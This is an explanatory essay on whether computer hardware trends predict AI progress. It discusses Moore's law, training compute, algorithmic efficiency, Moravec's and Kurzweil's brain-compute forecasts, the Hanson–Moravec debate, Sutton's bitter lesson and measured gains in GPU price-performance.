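# Does hardware progress predict AI progress?

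## What does it mean to predict AI from hardware progress?

Computer hardware has grown faster and cheaper at a roughly exponential rate since the 1960s, and many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) start from that record. Forecasters argue that because AI programs run on computers, AI should improve on much the same schedule as hardware. Critics mostly accept the hardware record but doubt that computers will get better at the things people want them to do on the same schedule.

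Some people argue that because computers once filled rooms and now fit in a pocket, AI will improve just as fast. Others reply that making a machine faster does not give it any more knowledge of medicine or law. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made the optimist's case in *Expect exponential progress*, published in The Christian Science Monitor in 2008. In 1965, he wrote, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a computer that took up its own building and cost $11 million in 2008 money. The computer in a 2008 cellphone was a million times cheaper and a thousand times more powerful, a billionfold gain in computing per dollar. In a more recent talk, which the online collection *Ray Kurzweil* transcribes, he repeated the building-to-smartphone comparison and forecast artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI, by 2029.

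Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, replied sceptically in Edge's *One Half a Manifesto*. He granted that speech recognition and translation had got better, but he thought that the core techniques of software had not kept up with hardware and that programs had become slower and more bloated as chips improved.

Kurzweil and Lanier do not quite contradict each other, because Kurzweil measures operations per dollar and Lanier judges programs. To find where they actually disagree, we have to distinguish several quantities.

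### The quantities

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors (tiny switches) on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, published a first version in 1965 with a doubling every year, and revised the period to two years in 1975. The law is a description of what manufacturers have achieved rather than a law of physics, and it doesn't cover AI.

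A FLOP, the unit for counting AI's computing, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Price-performance is how much computing a dollar buys, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts its growth at about 1.3-fold a year. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train an AI model. The magazine Asterisk breaks it into four factors that multiply together: training time, the number of processors, their peak speed, and utilisation, which is the share of the time they spend calculating. For example, ten thousand chips that each have a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and spend 40% of the time calculating would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment involving more than 100 experts.

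Peak speed is the only one of those factors that follows directly from better chips. Companies can also buy more chips, which is mostly how training compute has grown. The previous *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, much faster than chips have improved, and that investment is the main reason. The 2026 edition gives about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. A thousandfold gain takes 26 years at 1.3-fold a year, but a little over four years at fivefold. People use "hardware progress" to mean both better chips and growth in training compute, so an argument can easily switch between the two.

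Algorithmic progress is software improvement that achieves the same result with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it in two ways: by how much the training compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls, and by how much ability rises for a fixed amount of training compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* uses an estimate of threefold a year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain, so if training compute grows fivefold in a year and software becomes three times as efficient, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Falling AI prices also combine hardware and software progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of using openly downloadable models fell about threefold a year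 after adjusting for falling hardware prices.

Domain competence is reliable performance of the real tasks of a field, as opposed to raw speed or a test score. The sceptic's remark about medicine and law is half right. An ordinary program on a faster chip does the same thing sooner. With AI, developers can use the extra computation to train a larger model on more data, which produces a different program that may well contain more legal knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that leading models score above 90% on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, and are more accurate than physicians in some simulated diagnostic settings. AI has therefore gained medical knowledge, at least as measured by examinations, but the report also judges that such systems lack the reliability and consistency that real clinics require.

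### The argument, premise by premise

In full, the optimist's argument runs:

1. Computer hardware has improved exponentially for decades.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. AI ability follows hardware at a stable exchange rate, meaning that a given gain in hardware always brings the same gain in ability.
4. Therefore AI ability will improve at a predictable pace.

Manufacturing and price records can test the claim about the past, but the answer depends on what one measures. The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right* reports a 20-quadrillion-fold gain in computing power over 80 years, or one doubling about every eighteen months. Asterisk reports that the cost of a single transistor stopped falling in 2011, even as the number on each chip kept rising. Both can be true, so a forecaster has to say which measure they are using.

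Past records cannot settle whether the growth will continue. That depends on the physical limits of chips, the cost of factories and, because so much of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending, the money available. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that frontier training runs already cost about $500 million in computing, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that frontier compute has grown exponentially so far but may stop doing so if the revenue from scaling hits a ceiling or grows too slowly. Kurzweil's forecast required growth to speed up, since the first billionfold gain had taken about four decades and he expected the next one in 25 years.

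Predicting AI from hardware depends mostly on a stable exchange rate between computing and ability, which is also the hardest assumption to test. The roboticist Hans Moravec had worked out this idea in detail before Kurzweil's column. The ideal experiment would hold software and data fixed, vary only the computing, and check whether equal gains in computing bring equal gains in ability at every scale and on every kind of task. No one has run this experiment. A forum essay, *on ai and compute*, writes the relation as Capability = Compute × Algorithms and treats the effectiveness of the algorithms as an unknown. With that factor unknown, a decade of rapid AI progress could be due as much to better algorithms as to better hardware.

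Scaling laws come closest to the ideal experiment. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its computing, data and size. In the version that Asterisk cites, ten times the computing lowers the error by about 11%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees". They also predict technical error rather than usefulness. OpenAI discontinued its model GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues from a theoretical model that the returns to computing shrink so much that a developer who scales exponentially faster than everyone else will eventually have little advantage. If this is right, there is no fixed rate at which more computing produces more ability, at least as the paper measures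 ability.

One can test the conclusion by comparing dated forecasts with what happened. Even a good match would leave the premises in some doubt, because computing, algorithmic efficiency and the size of training datasets have all grown exponentially. A forecast based on hardware alone will look right as long as the three grow together, even if hardware causes only part of the progress. It will go wrong when one of the other two slows down.

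### Pace and guarantee

The argument so far concerns the *pace claim*, that AI ability improves at a rate one can predict from the hardware trend. It is often accompanied by the *guarantee claim*, that enough hardware progress ensures that a technology's software and domain problems get solved. Kurzweil's column in The Christian Science Monitor moves from a statement about rate to a guarantee within a few sentences. It forecasts another billionfold gain in 25 years, then adds that the growth in computing speed "will unlock a solution to global warming". The billionfold gain could arrive on schedule without global warming being solved.

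Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in 2018 on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy that computing power had improved roughly ten-billion-fold without making anyone ten billion times happier. He argued that people do not value computing for its own sake, and that turning it into something they do value, such as better health, is hard and seems to bring sharply diminishing returns.

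A person can hold either claim without the other. Someone might expect AI test scores to climb on schedule for another decade and still doubt that any score will produce a system a hospital can leave unsupervised. That person accepts the pace claim and rejects the guarantee. The reverse position is also coherent. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) contains the statement that AI systems can in theory perform any information-processing task arbitrarily well, "given sufficient resources and training data". This is close to a guarantee with no date on it, and one could believe it while thinking that chip trends are useless for working out when. (It is also weaker than a guarantee from hardware alone, since faster chips do not supply the training data.)

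The guarantee claim requires hardware to be *sufficient*, meaning that it brings the result with nothing else added. That is much stronger than calling hardware *necessary*, meaning that the result cannot happen without it, or *helpful*, meaning that more of it makes the result more likely or sooner. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, thought hardware was necessary but not sufficient. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI also needs software, and that getting it would require people to understand the brain in detail, find a way to duplicate brains, or create an equivalent from scratch. He did not expect human-level AI by 2045. Hardware can also be helpful without being necessary. For example, if better software cuts a job from 10,000 chips to 1,000, a developer with old chips may manage without new ones.

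The pace claim requires only that hardware and AI ability keep moving together in a fixed relation, for whatever reason, even if better hardware isn't sufficient for AI progress. Plenty of evidence shows that more computing helps AI, but that evidence alone establishes neither the pace claim nor the sufficiency claim.

### What a thousandfold gain would bring

Suppose a law firm uses an AI system to check contracts, and the hardware behind it improves 1,000-fold. How much the firm benefits depends on the relationship between hardware progress and AI progress. Three simple versions of that relationship cover most of the positions in the dispute.

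| Exchange rate | Rule | Before | After a 1,000-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Results rise by the same factor as hardware | 10 contracts read an hour | 10,000 contracts read an hour |
| Fixed step | Each tenfold gain adds one step | Grade 4 for quality of analysis | Grade 7 |
| Bottleneck | Something other than hardware sets the limit | 10 contracts a day past the one lawyer who must sign | 10 contracts a day |

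All three could be true at the same firm in the same year, because reading speed, quality of analysis and finished work are different results. An optimist and a sceptic can each support their view with numbers by picking a different one.

People tend to misjudge the case in which each tenfold increase in hardware improves the result by a fixed step. A thousandfold increase then adds three steps. The result equals *a* + *b* log₁₀(hardware), so it rises in a straight line while hardware grows exponentially. If hardware doubles every two years, each step takes about 6.6 years. Felten pointed to chess programs, whose ratings had climbed along a nearly straight line for more than thirty years while computing power grew exponentially and algorithms improved similarly fast. Progress like this is perfectly predictable from hardware growth, but it is not as fast as hardware growth. The formula also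 doesn't measure how much a step is worth. One grade in contract analysis, for example, might be the difference between a law student's reading and a partner's.

Bottlenecks can make a task take longer even when the hardware improves. Lanier described an old laptop that took about an hour to index his files, and a newer one, faster in every dimension, that took all night. Disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to the disks, and the work many programs do grows faster than the amount of data they handle.

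But people also work around bottlenecks. Asterisk, writing when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model, noted that the arithmetic speed of chips had grown 90,000-fold in twenty years, while memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reach the chip, had grown only 30-fold. If memory bandwidth set the limit, training compute could grow no more than about threefold by 2030, and GPT-5 might not arrive until 2040. OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025. That date alone is weak evidence, because OpenAI chooses which model gets the name, but training compute has also grown fivefold a year, faster than the limit would allow. Asterisk had listed possible ways around the limit, including FlashAttention, which runs part of the model with fewer reads and writes to memory.

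Most real cases probably lie between a full gain and none. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research as a range of tasks, some of which only humans can do. Doing more of one task cannot fully make up for doing too little of another. Suppose AI can do half the tasks, the available computing starts out equivalent to the human workforce, and the parameter for how easily one task can substitute for another is 0.61, the paper's value. By the paper's formula, a thousandfold increase in computing then raises research output 2.9-fold, and unlimited computing would raise it only 2.96-fold. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same increase raises output about 100-fold.

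## Why would AI advance at the pace of computer hardware?

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) is the most detailed defence of the claim that AI advances at the pace of computer hardware. Moravec built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and in his experience AI programs improved about as fast as researchers got access to faster computers. He measured computer speed in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is one elementary step of a program, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory.

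### Harder tasks for faster machines

Most of Moravec's evidence came from computer vision, his own field. Over thirty years, researchers had written programs that did harder and harder things with a camera image, and each new kind of task seemed to need a machine about ten times faster than the last.

| Machine speed | What a vision program can do in real time, according to Moravec |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
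| 10 MIPS | Follow a complex patch of grey, as cruise missiles do |
| 100 MIPS | Follow a road, as the self-driving Navlab vehicles did on long trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly an extrapolation. Programs had taken about an hour to find objects in clutter at 10 MIPS, so a machine a thousand times faster would take under four seconds.

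Moravec wrote that AI improves "at the same pace" as hardware, but in his examples, each tenfold gain in speed adds only one more task. This is the fixed-step relationship from the contract-checking example.

He also explained how faster machines lead to better software. At 1 MIPS, the best programs were small and programmers tuned them by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had more adjustable settings than any programmer could manage, and letting the programs learn the settings from examples worked better. In the late 1980s, for example, programs for reading printed text ran on 10-MIPS machines and relied on hand-made detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, they could learn unusual typefaces from samples. The extra speed let people write a different kind of program, which Lanier overlooked when he complained that software had not kept up with hardware.

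### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

If AI progress follows hardware progress, AI should have advanced greatly between 1960 and 1990, when computers in general improved 100,000-fold. Most researchers thought it had advanced little. Moravec replied that the gains had given more AI researchers cheaper machines rather than much faster ones. In the 1960s, a laboratory might have had a machine that cost a few million dollars and ran at a good fraction of 1 MIPS. In the mid-1980s, each researcher might have had a $10,000 workstation that ran at about 1 MIPS.

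Moravec's table of historical machines supports the 100,000-fold figure for computing *per dollar*. The speed of the fastest machines grew less. By his numbers, IBM's 7090 ran at about 0.3 MIPS in 1959 and the Cray-2 supercomputer at about 800 MIPS in 1985, a gain of about 2,500-fold.

After 1990 the computing power available to a single AI program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. Programs began to transcribe speech, and robots that could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s drove across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had been unable to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, so at 1 MIPS the proof would have taken nearly five years.

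This is suggestive, but many other things changed in the 1990s, and Moravec chose examples that had succeeded. Chess is a better comparison, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines even in the decades when other AI researchers had little computing power. Chess programs improved steadily from a beginner's rating in 1956 to world-champion level in 1997, while the rest of AI made little progress. But brute calculation works unusually well in chess, as the neural network researcher Włodzisław Duch pointed out in a comment on Moravec's essay.

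Moravec pictured human skills as a landscape and computing power as water rising over it. The water had flooded the lowlands of arithmetic and rote memory half a century earlier, and had since reached the foothills of chess and theorem proving. He expected it to cover the peaks, where he put locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, within another fifty years. The picture assumes that each task requires a fixed amount of computing power, but better software would reduce that amount and missing data would increase it. AI has also not quite followed the order he pictured. Programs could hold a fluent conversation before robots could match human hand-eye coordination, though he had put both skills among the peaks.

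### From the retina to the brain

To predict when computers would match all human abilities, Moravec needed to estimate how much computing a brain does. He started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because its function is well understood and robot vision programs do something similar.

1. The optic nerve carries about a million signals from the retina. Each reports an edge or a movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second.
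2. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If all brain tissue does as much computing per cubic centimetre, the whole brain is worth 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.
4. The brain stores most of its memories in about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. At one byte each, that makes 100 trillion bytes, or 100 million megabytes.

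The third step is the weakest. Anders Sandberg, another commenter, doubted that the retina is typical of the brain and preferred to count neurons. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which would lower the estimate to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS. He also counted the signals that pass between groups of neurons in the cortex, and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec defended using volume, arguing that evolution can build two small neurons as easily as one big one. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing for its size than the rest of the brain.

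Moravec tested his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each. Matching it at chess would therefore have taken an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply that fraction of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured the fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible, so the comparison adds little support for his estimate.

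Moravec's own estimate had also changed. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that he had estimated 1 trillion operations a second in the 1970s, 10 trillion in the 1980s, when he scaled up from the retina by neuron count, and 100 trillion in the 1990s, when he scaled by volume instead. A hundredfold error shifts the forecast by only about ten years, because exponential growth makes up the difference in under seven doublings, at 18 months each.

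To set a date, Moravec estimated when a machine costing about $1,000 would reach 100 million MIPS, and he forecast the 2020s. The 1997 home computer in his table gave 119 MIPS per $1,000, so reaching that level would take a little under twenty doublings. Computing per dollar had lately been doubling every year, and at that rate the machine would arrive around 2017. Doubling every 18 months would put it around 2027, and doubling every two years around 2036.

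### The forecast against a 2025 graphics card

The graphics card does more arithmetic than any other part of a home computer today. On its *GeForce RTX 5090* product page, NVIDIA describes that card as the most powerful GeForce ever made and lists 32 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA's technical description of the chip lists a peak speed of 104.8 trillion operations a second, for both decimal and whole numbers. Moravec's 100 million MIPS is 100 trillion instructions a second, so his forecast was almost exactly right on speed. The card's launch price was $1,999, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090* (2025). That is twice Moravec's budget, though US prices have roughly doubled since 1997, and it doesn't include the rest of the computer.

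The match is less exact than it looks, because MIPS and FLOP measure different things. Nvidia's figure is 21,760 processor cores times 2.4 billion cycles a second times two, because a core can multiply and add in a single step, which counts as two operations. Counted as instructions, the peak is about 52 trillion a second. Moravec also took his MIPS from test programs that exercised memory as well as arithmetic, whereas a peak figure assumes that every core is always busy. In 1992 he had tried to run a robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors, but they spent so long waiting for each other that he never got more than about 40 MIPS from it, compared with 20 from the computer on his desk. On the other hand, AI programs can often use very coarse numbers, for which the card's peak is sixteen times higher. Overall, it seems fair to say that hardware speed is roughly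 on schedule.

The card's memory, however, is too small by a factor of about 3,000. It has 32 gigabytes, and Moravec estimated that matching the brain would take 100,000. He had expected memory and speed to grow together, at about a megabyte for each MIPS, because buyers weigh whether their next dollar is better spent on speed or memory. He did mention that video processors have far less memory for their speed, and a graphics card is a processor of that kind.

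Moravec estimated the computing power needed to run a human-level mind, but somebody also has to produce the program, so buying the card is not enough. He expected factories to train robot programs on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own computer. Today's largest training runs use over 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the card about 30,000 years at 104.8 trillion operations a second. To finish in 100 days, a developer needs more than 100,000 times the card's speed. Bio Anchors, a forecast that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, also tried to estimate what training would require.

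### Robin Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson wrote to Moravec within weeks after the essay appeared. He said the essay had made him seriously consider becoming more hopeful about AI, then raised two objections.

Hanson asked whose computer sets the pace of AI progress. If it is the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it is the best machine that any AI researcher has, Moravec had to show that the best machines had also stayed near 1 MIPS, but Hanson thought some researchers had used Connection Machine supercomputers before 1990.

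Moravec had a good answer on the history. A few AI laboratories had Connection Machines but hardly used them, for the reason he had discovered himself. Real supercomputers went to nuclear weapons designers and codebreakers, and all the money spent on AI over decades would not have bought a serious one.

Moravec had more trouble with the thought experiment of giving everyone's equipment to 1% of the laboratories. He agreed that this would multiply their computing by 100 and put them about seven years ahead, but said the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, the plan would be worth it even then. Moravec then made a small model, assuming that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, that a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, and that the price of computing halves every year. In this model, 1,000 researchers would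 have the hardware in year 20, while ten researchers who spent the same budget on supercomputers would have it in year 14. But he did not believe that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries by then, because discoveries depend on luck and luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

Hanson was right about this, because Moravec's reply adds a second input, the amount of trial and error that people can do, so the hardware trend alone cannot give the date. Hanson asked for a formula that gives the rate of discovery for any mix of researchers and machines, and Tadepalli's model of AI research, which has human and machine tasks, is one. Since that exchange, companies have done something close to what Hanson described, though without the firings. Moravec told another commenter that a crash programme would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that no one saw enough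 reason to pay for it. Companies now spend that much on a single frontier training run.

Hanson also objected to the choice of examples. Many AI researchers had long avoided chess, vision, speech and handwriting because they thought processor speed limited progress in those fields. They had gone into fields where they thought the limit was knowledge, meaning how many facts a program has. It is unsurprising that progress follows processor speed in fields already thought to be limited by it, and this is little evidence about progress in other fields.

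Moravec replied that the founders of AI had made a "giant mistake" when they tried to capture intelligence by writing down conscious reasoning. He thought that most human skill is unconscious and requires trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether he agreed that faster hardware might not speed up the gathering of that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but said that bigger systems would need much more experimentation and data gathering, which he hoped a commercial robot industry would do.

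Hanson was right that the evidence was biased, and in 1998 nobody could infer from chess and vision that law or medicine would go the same way. But Moravec had the better idea of how machines would acquire knowledge. Programs have learned enough law and medicine from huge amounts of text to pass examinations. This takes enormous computing power but doesn't require experts to type in facts. People had written the text for other reasons and put it online. Where no such store of data exists, Hanson's objection still applies.

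### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Moravec mostly extended a curve, while Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tried to explain it. He had plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years until 1950, then every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. Chips were the fifth technology on the plot, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. Kurzweil argued that each technology improves slowly, then fast, then levels off, and a new one takes over. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

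The two main quantities in his model are *V*, the computing that a dollar buys, and *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that computing per dollar is proportional to knowledge, so *V* = *c*₁*W*, and that computers help people gain knowledge, so *W* grows at the rate *c*₂*V*. Combining the equations gives *W* a growth rate of *c*₁*c*₂*W*. Because this rate is proportional to *W*, both *W* and *V* grow exponentially. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, their percentage growth rate increases over time.

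AI ability does not appear in these equations. If they are right, they support the premise that hardware will keep improving, but they don't show how much AI ability will improve as a result. Kurzweil called brain-sized hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition" and expected the software to come mainly from scans of the human brain that engineers could copy. He thought that scanning would improve exponentially too, and that by 2030 robots the size of blood cells could scan a brain from the inside. His forecast for AI therefore depended on exponential progress in both hardware and brain scanning. He also suggested, more briefly, that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then go through all of the world's literature, which is much closer to how developers train language models.

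Kurzweil's hardware dates were too early. He estimated the brain's computing power at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations a second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. That is 200 times Moravec's figure, and he expected $1,000 to buy it around 2023. The RTX 5090 came out in 2025 at twice that price and reaches about 1/190 of the target at ordinary precision, or 1/12 at the lowest precision it supports. From Moravec's 1997 home computer to this card, computing per dollar doubled roughly every year and a half. That was fast enough for Moravec's forecast, but Kurzweil had assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking.

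### The bitter lesson

Neither man explained why AI researchers would make good use of the extra hardware. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on programs that learn by trial and error, suggested that in the long run they have little choice. He observed that the available computing looks roughly fixed over the few years a research project lasts, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what experts know. But computing keeps getting cheaper, and sooner or later a simpler method that can use more of it outperforms the one built on expert knowledge. He named two methods that seem to benefit from any amount of computing: search (trying out very many possibilities) and learning.

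Sutton gave four cases. Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess by searching deeply, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. Researchers working on the board game Go spent years trying to avoid search, until programs that combined search with learning from games against themselves made that work irrelevant. In a 1970s speech recognition contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, statistical methods beat programs with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from images replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

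These cases make a good argument about which methods win, but they are less informative about when. Success in Go came twenty years after success in chess, and the date depended on self-play as well as on faster machines. Sutton's account of speech recognition includes a similar condition: massive computing became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". A forecaster could not predict from hardware trends alone when someone would find that means.

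A week later, the roboticist Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the human work had only shifted to other tasks. People designed the front end of the image-recognition networks that Sutton praised so that they would recognise an object anywhere in the picture. People also chose each network's structure and labelled its training images. Even so, one network mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mph speed limit sign, which no person would do, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks added that Moore's law was slowing, and that training had become too expensive for universities, which he called unsustainable.

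Brooks's first example has not held up well. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, point out that a more general design, the transformer, later beat those networks at vision, though only once developers trained it on far more than a million images. Sutton would have predicted this. The expense has not stopped progress so far either, since companies have paid for what universities could not. But Brooks was right that people still had to invent the transformer and collect the images, and faster chips alone do neither. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts Sutton's lesson but asks how widely it applies, since some problems may not be enough like search or learning.

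### Computing, data and algorithms together

Shah and colleagues quote both Moravec and Sutton, but base their argument on more than hardware. They claim that increases in computing, data and algorithmic efficiency together drove past progress, that all three can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for about five years, and that this growth will continue to produce meaningful gains in ability.

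Shah and colleagues are most confident about the past, where they call the evidence strong. For the next five years they rely largely on a 2024 study by Jaime Sevilla and others, who examined whether a developer could train a model with 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4. They looked for obstacles in electricity, chip supply, data and the time signals take to pass through a very large network, and found none that would rule it out. Training compute would still have to keep growing fourfold a year, while even mobile phone adoption only doubled each year at its fastest. Companies would also have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars, which Shah and colleagues think they will do only if the models along the way prove valuable enough.

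They are least sure of the final step, that more inputs will lead to more ability. They believe it mainly because it has worked so far. They say it would be surprising if it stopped working, but that it certainly could. They don't put a number on "meaningful", so their claim might still be true if AI improved much more slowly.

Moravec expected AI ability to follow hardware on a predictable schedule. Shah and colleagues assume only that ability will not jump far ahead while computing and research effort grow gradually, and they explicitly set no limit on how fast progress might be in calendar time. They find it plausible that AI systems will take over much of AI research and speed it up, leading to still better systems. AI would then advance faster than the hardware trend suggests, and a forecast based only on chips would predict advances later than they occurred.

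## How fast has hardware improved, and has the pace held?

Moravec and Kurzweil both counted on hardware improving for decades after they wrote, and it did. But transistor counts, energy use, speed and price no longer improve together, so the pace has held on some measures and slowed on others.

### Smaller transistors

In 1965, Moore projected that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975. He later called this "a wild extrapolation". People often quote a doubling time of eighteen months instead of Moore's later figure of two years. The eighteen-month figure comes from his Intel colleague David House, who reasoned that chips' speed would grow faster than their transistor count because smaller transistors also work better.

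Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained part of the reason in 1974. As a transistor shrinks, the power it needs falls in proportion to its area, so a square millimetre of chip gives off the same heat however many transistors it holds. Manufacturers could therefore add transistors and run them faster without overheating the chip. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, when engineers could no longer lower the voltage much without the transistors leaking current.

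Since then, most of the extra speed has come from doing more things at once. The graphics card that roughly met Moravec's forecast runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second, a rate Intel's desktop processors had passed by the end of 2002. It is far faster than those processors because it has many more cores. A program gains from this only if its work can be split into thousands of parts. Many ordinary programs can't be split this way, but neural networks can, because most of their work is multiplying large grids of numbers.

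Gains in energy efficiency slowed at about the same time. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computers, found that the number of computations per unit of energy had doubled every 1.57 years for about half a century. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger found that after 2000 it doubled about every 2.6 years. The slowdown reduced the gain over a decade from about 80-fold to about 14-fold.

Growth in transistor counts has held up better, though chip designers report that progress has been slower than Moore's law since about 2010. In September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered the law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, disagreed. Both had an interest in the answer, since Intel was trying to regain its lead in manufacturing and Nvidia sells chips that owe much of their speed to their design.

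Even where the pace held, maintaining it took more and more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb, 2020) estimates that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The cost of the tools that print chips doubles every four years. Chipmakers also used Moore's law as a planning target, so the trend partly reflected how much they were willing to spend to meet it. A forecaster who extends the trend therefore assumes that someone will keep paying to maintain it.

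### Chips made for AI

AI developers mostly use graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia and others have adapted for AI. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) measured the chips that Nvidia released for data centres from the mid-2000s through 2025. The last column below converts the doubling times they found into gains over ten years. The chip stores a 16-bit number in 16 binary digits, and using fewer digits makes arithmetic less precise.

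| Measure | Doubling time in years | Increase over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers | 1.43 | about 130-fold |
| Speed with 32-bit numbers | 1.67 | about 63-fold |
| Speed with 64-bit numbers | 2.05 to 3.79 | 6- to 29-fold |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 | about 8-fold |
| Price of a chip | 5.03 | about 4-fold |
| Power use | 15 | about 1.6-fold |

The 16-bit speed that AI programs use has improved faster than Moore's law, while the 64-bit speed that many scientific simulations need has not. Nvidia could favor 16-bit speed because neural networks tolerate imprecise arithmetic. A 16-bit calculation needs less chip area than a 32-bit one and half as much memory. In 2017 Nvidia also added tensor cores, circuits that only multiply and add small grids of numbers. Each first-generation tensor core could do 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle, while an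 ordinary core does one of each.

Estimates of the pace depend on how they treat these changes. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, estimates a gain of 36% a year at 16 bits and treats the gains from tensor cores and new number formats as additional. The 1.43-year doubling time in the table is a gain of 62% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues include tensor operations in their estimate and argue that separating them understates progress. Their choice seems right for forecasting AI, since AI developers use tensor cores.

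Del Sozzo and colleagues also think the best-known estimate, Huang's law, is too high. Named after Nvidia's chief executive, it holds that AI chips double in speed about every 1.08 years, according to a comparison by Epoch AI, which tracks the inputs to AI. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that it compares the 16-bit speed of older chips with the 4-bit speed of newer ones, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Using fewer bits is a form of specialisation that does make chips faster. Going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4 can double the speed each time, but this source of speed is nearly used up, because two more halvings would leave only one bit.

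### What a dollar buys

A faster chip is less of an improvement if it also costs more. Estimates of how quickly AI chips' price-performance improves have risen. When Epoch AI introduced its hardware database, it found that leading chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, in line with the 1.3-fold figure given earlier. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated the gain since 2023 at 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%.

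Epoch AI calculated the newer figure differently. It added up the computing power of all the chips sold in each quarter, across 24 kinds, and divided by what buyers had paid, adjusted for inflation. This gives popular chips more weight than rare ones. Epoch AI also multiplied each chip's speed by the number of bits in its arithmetic, which avoids the problem with Huang's law because switching from one 16-bit operation to two 8-bit ones doesn't count as an improvement.

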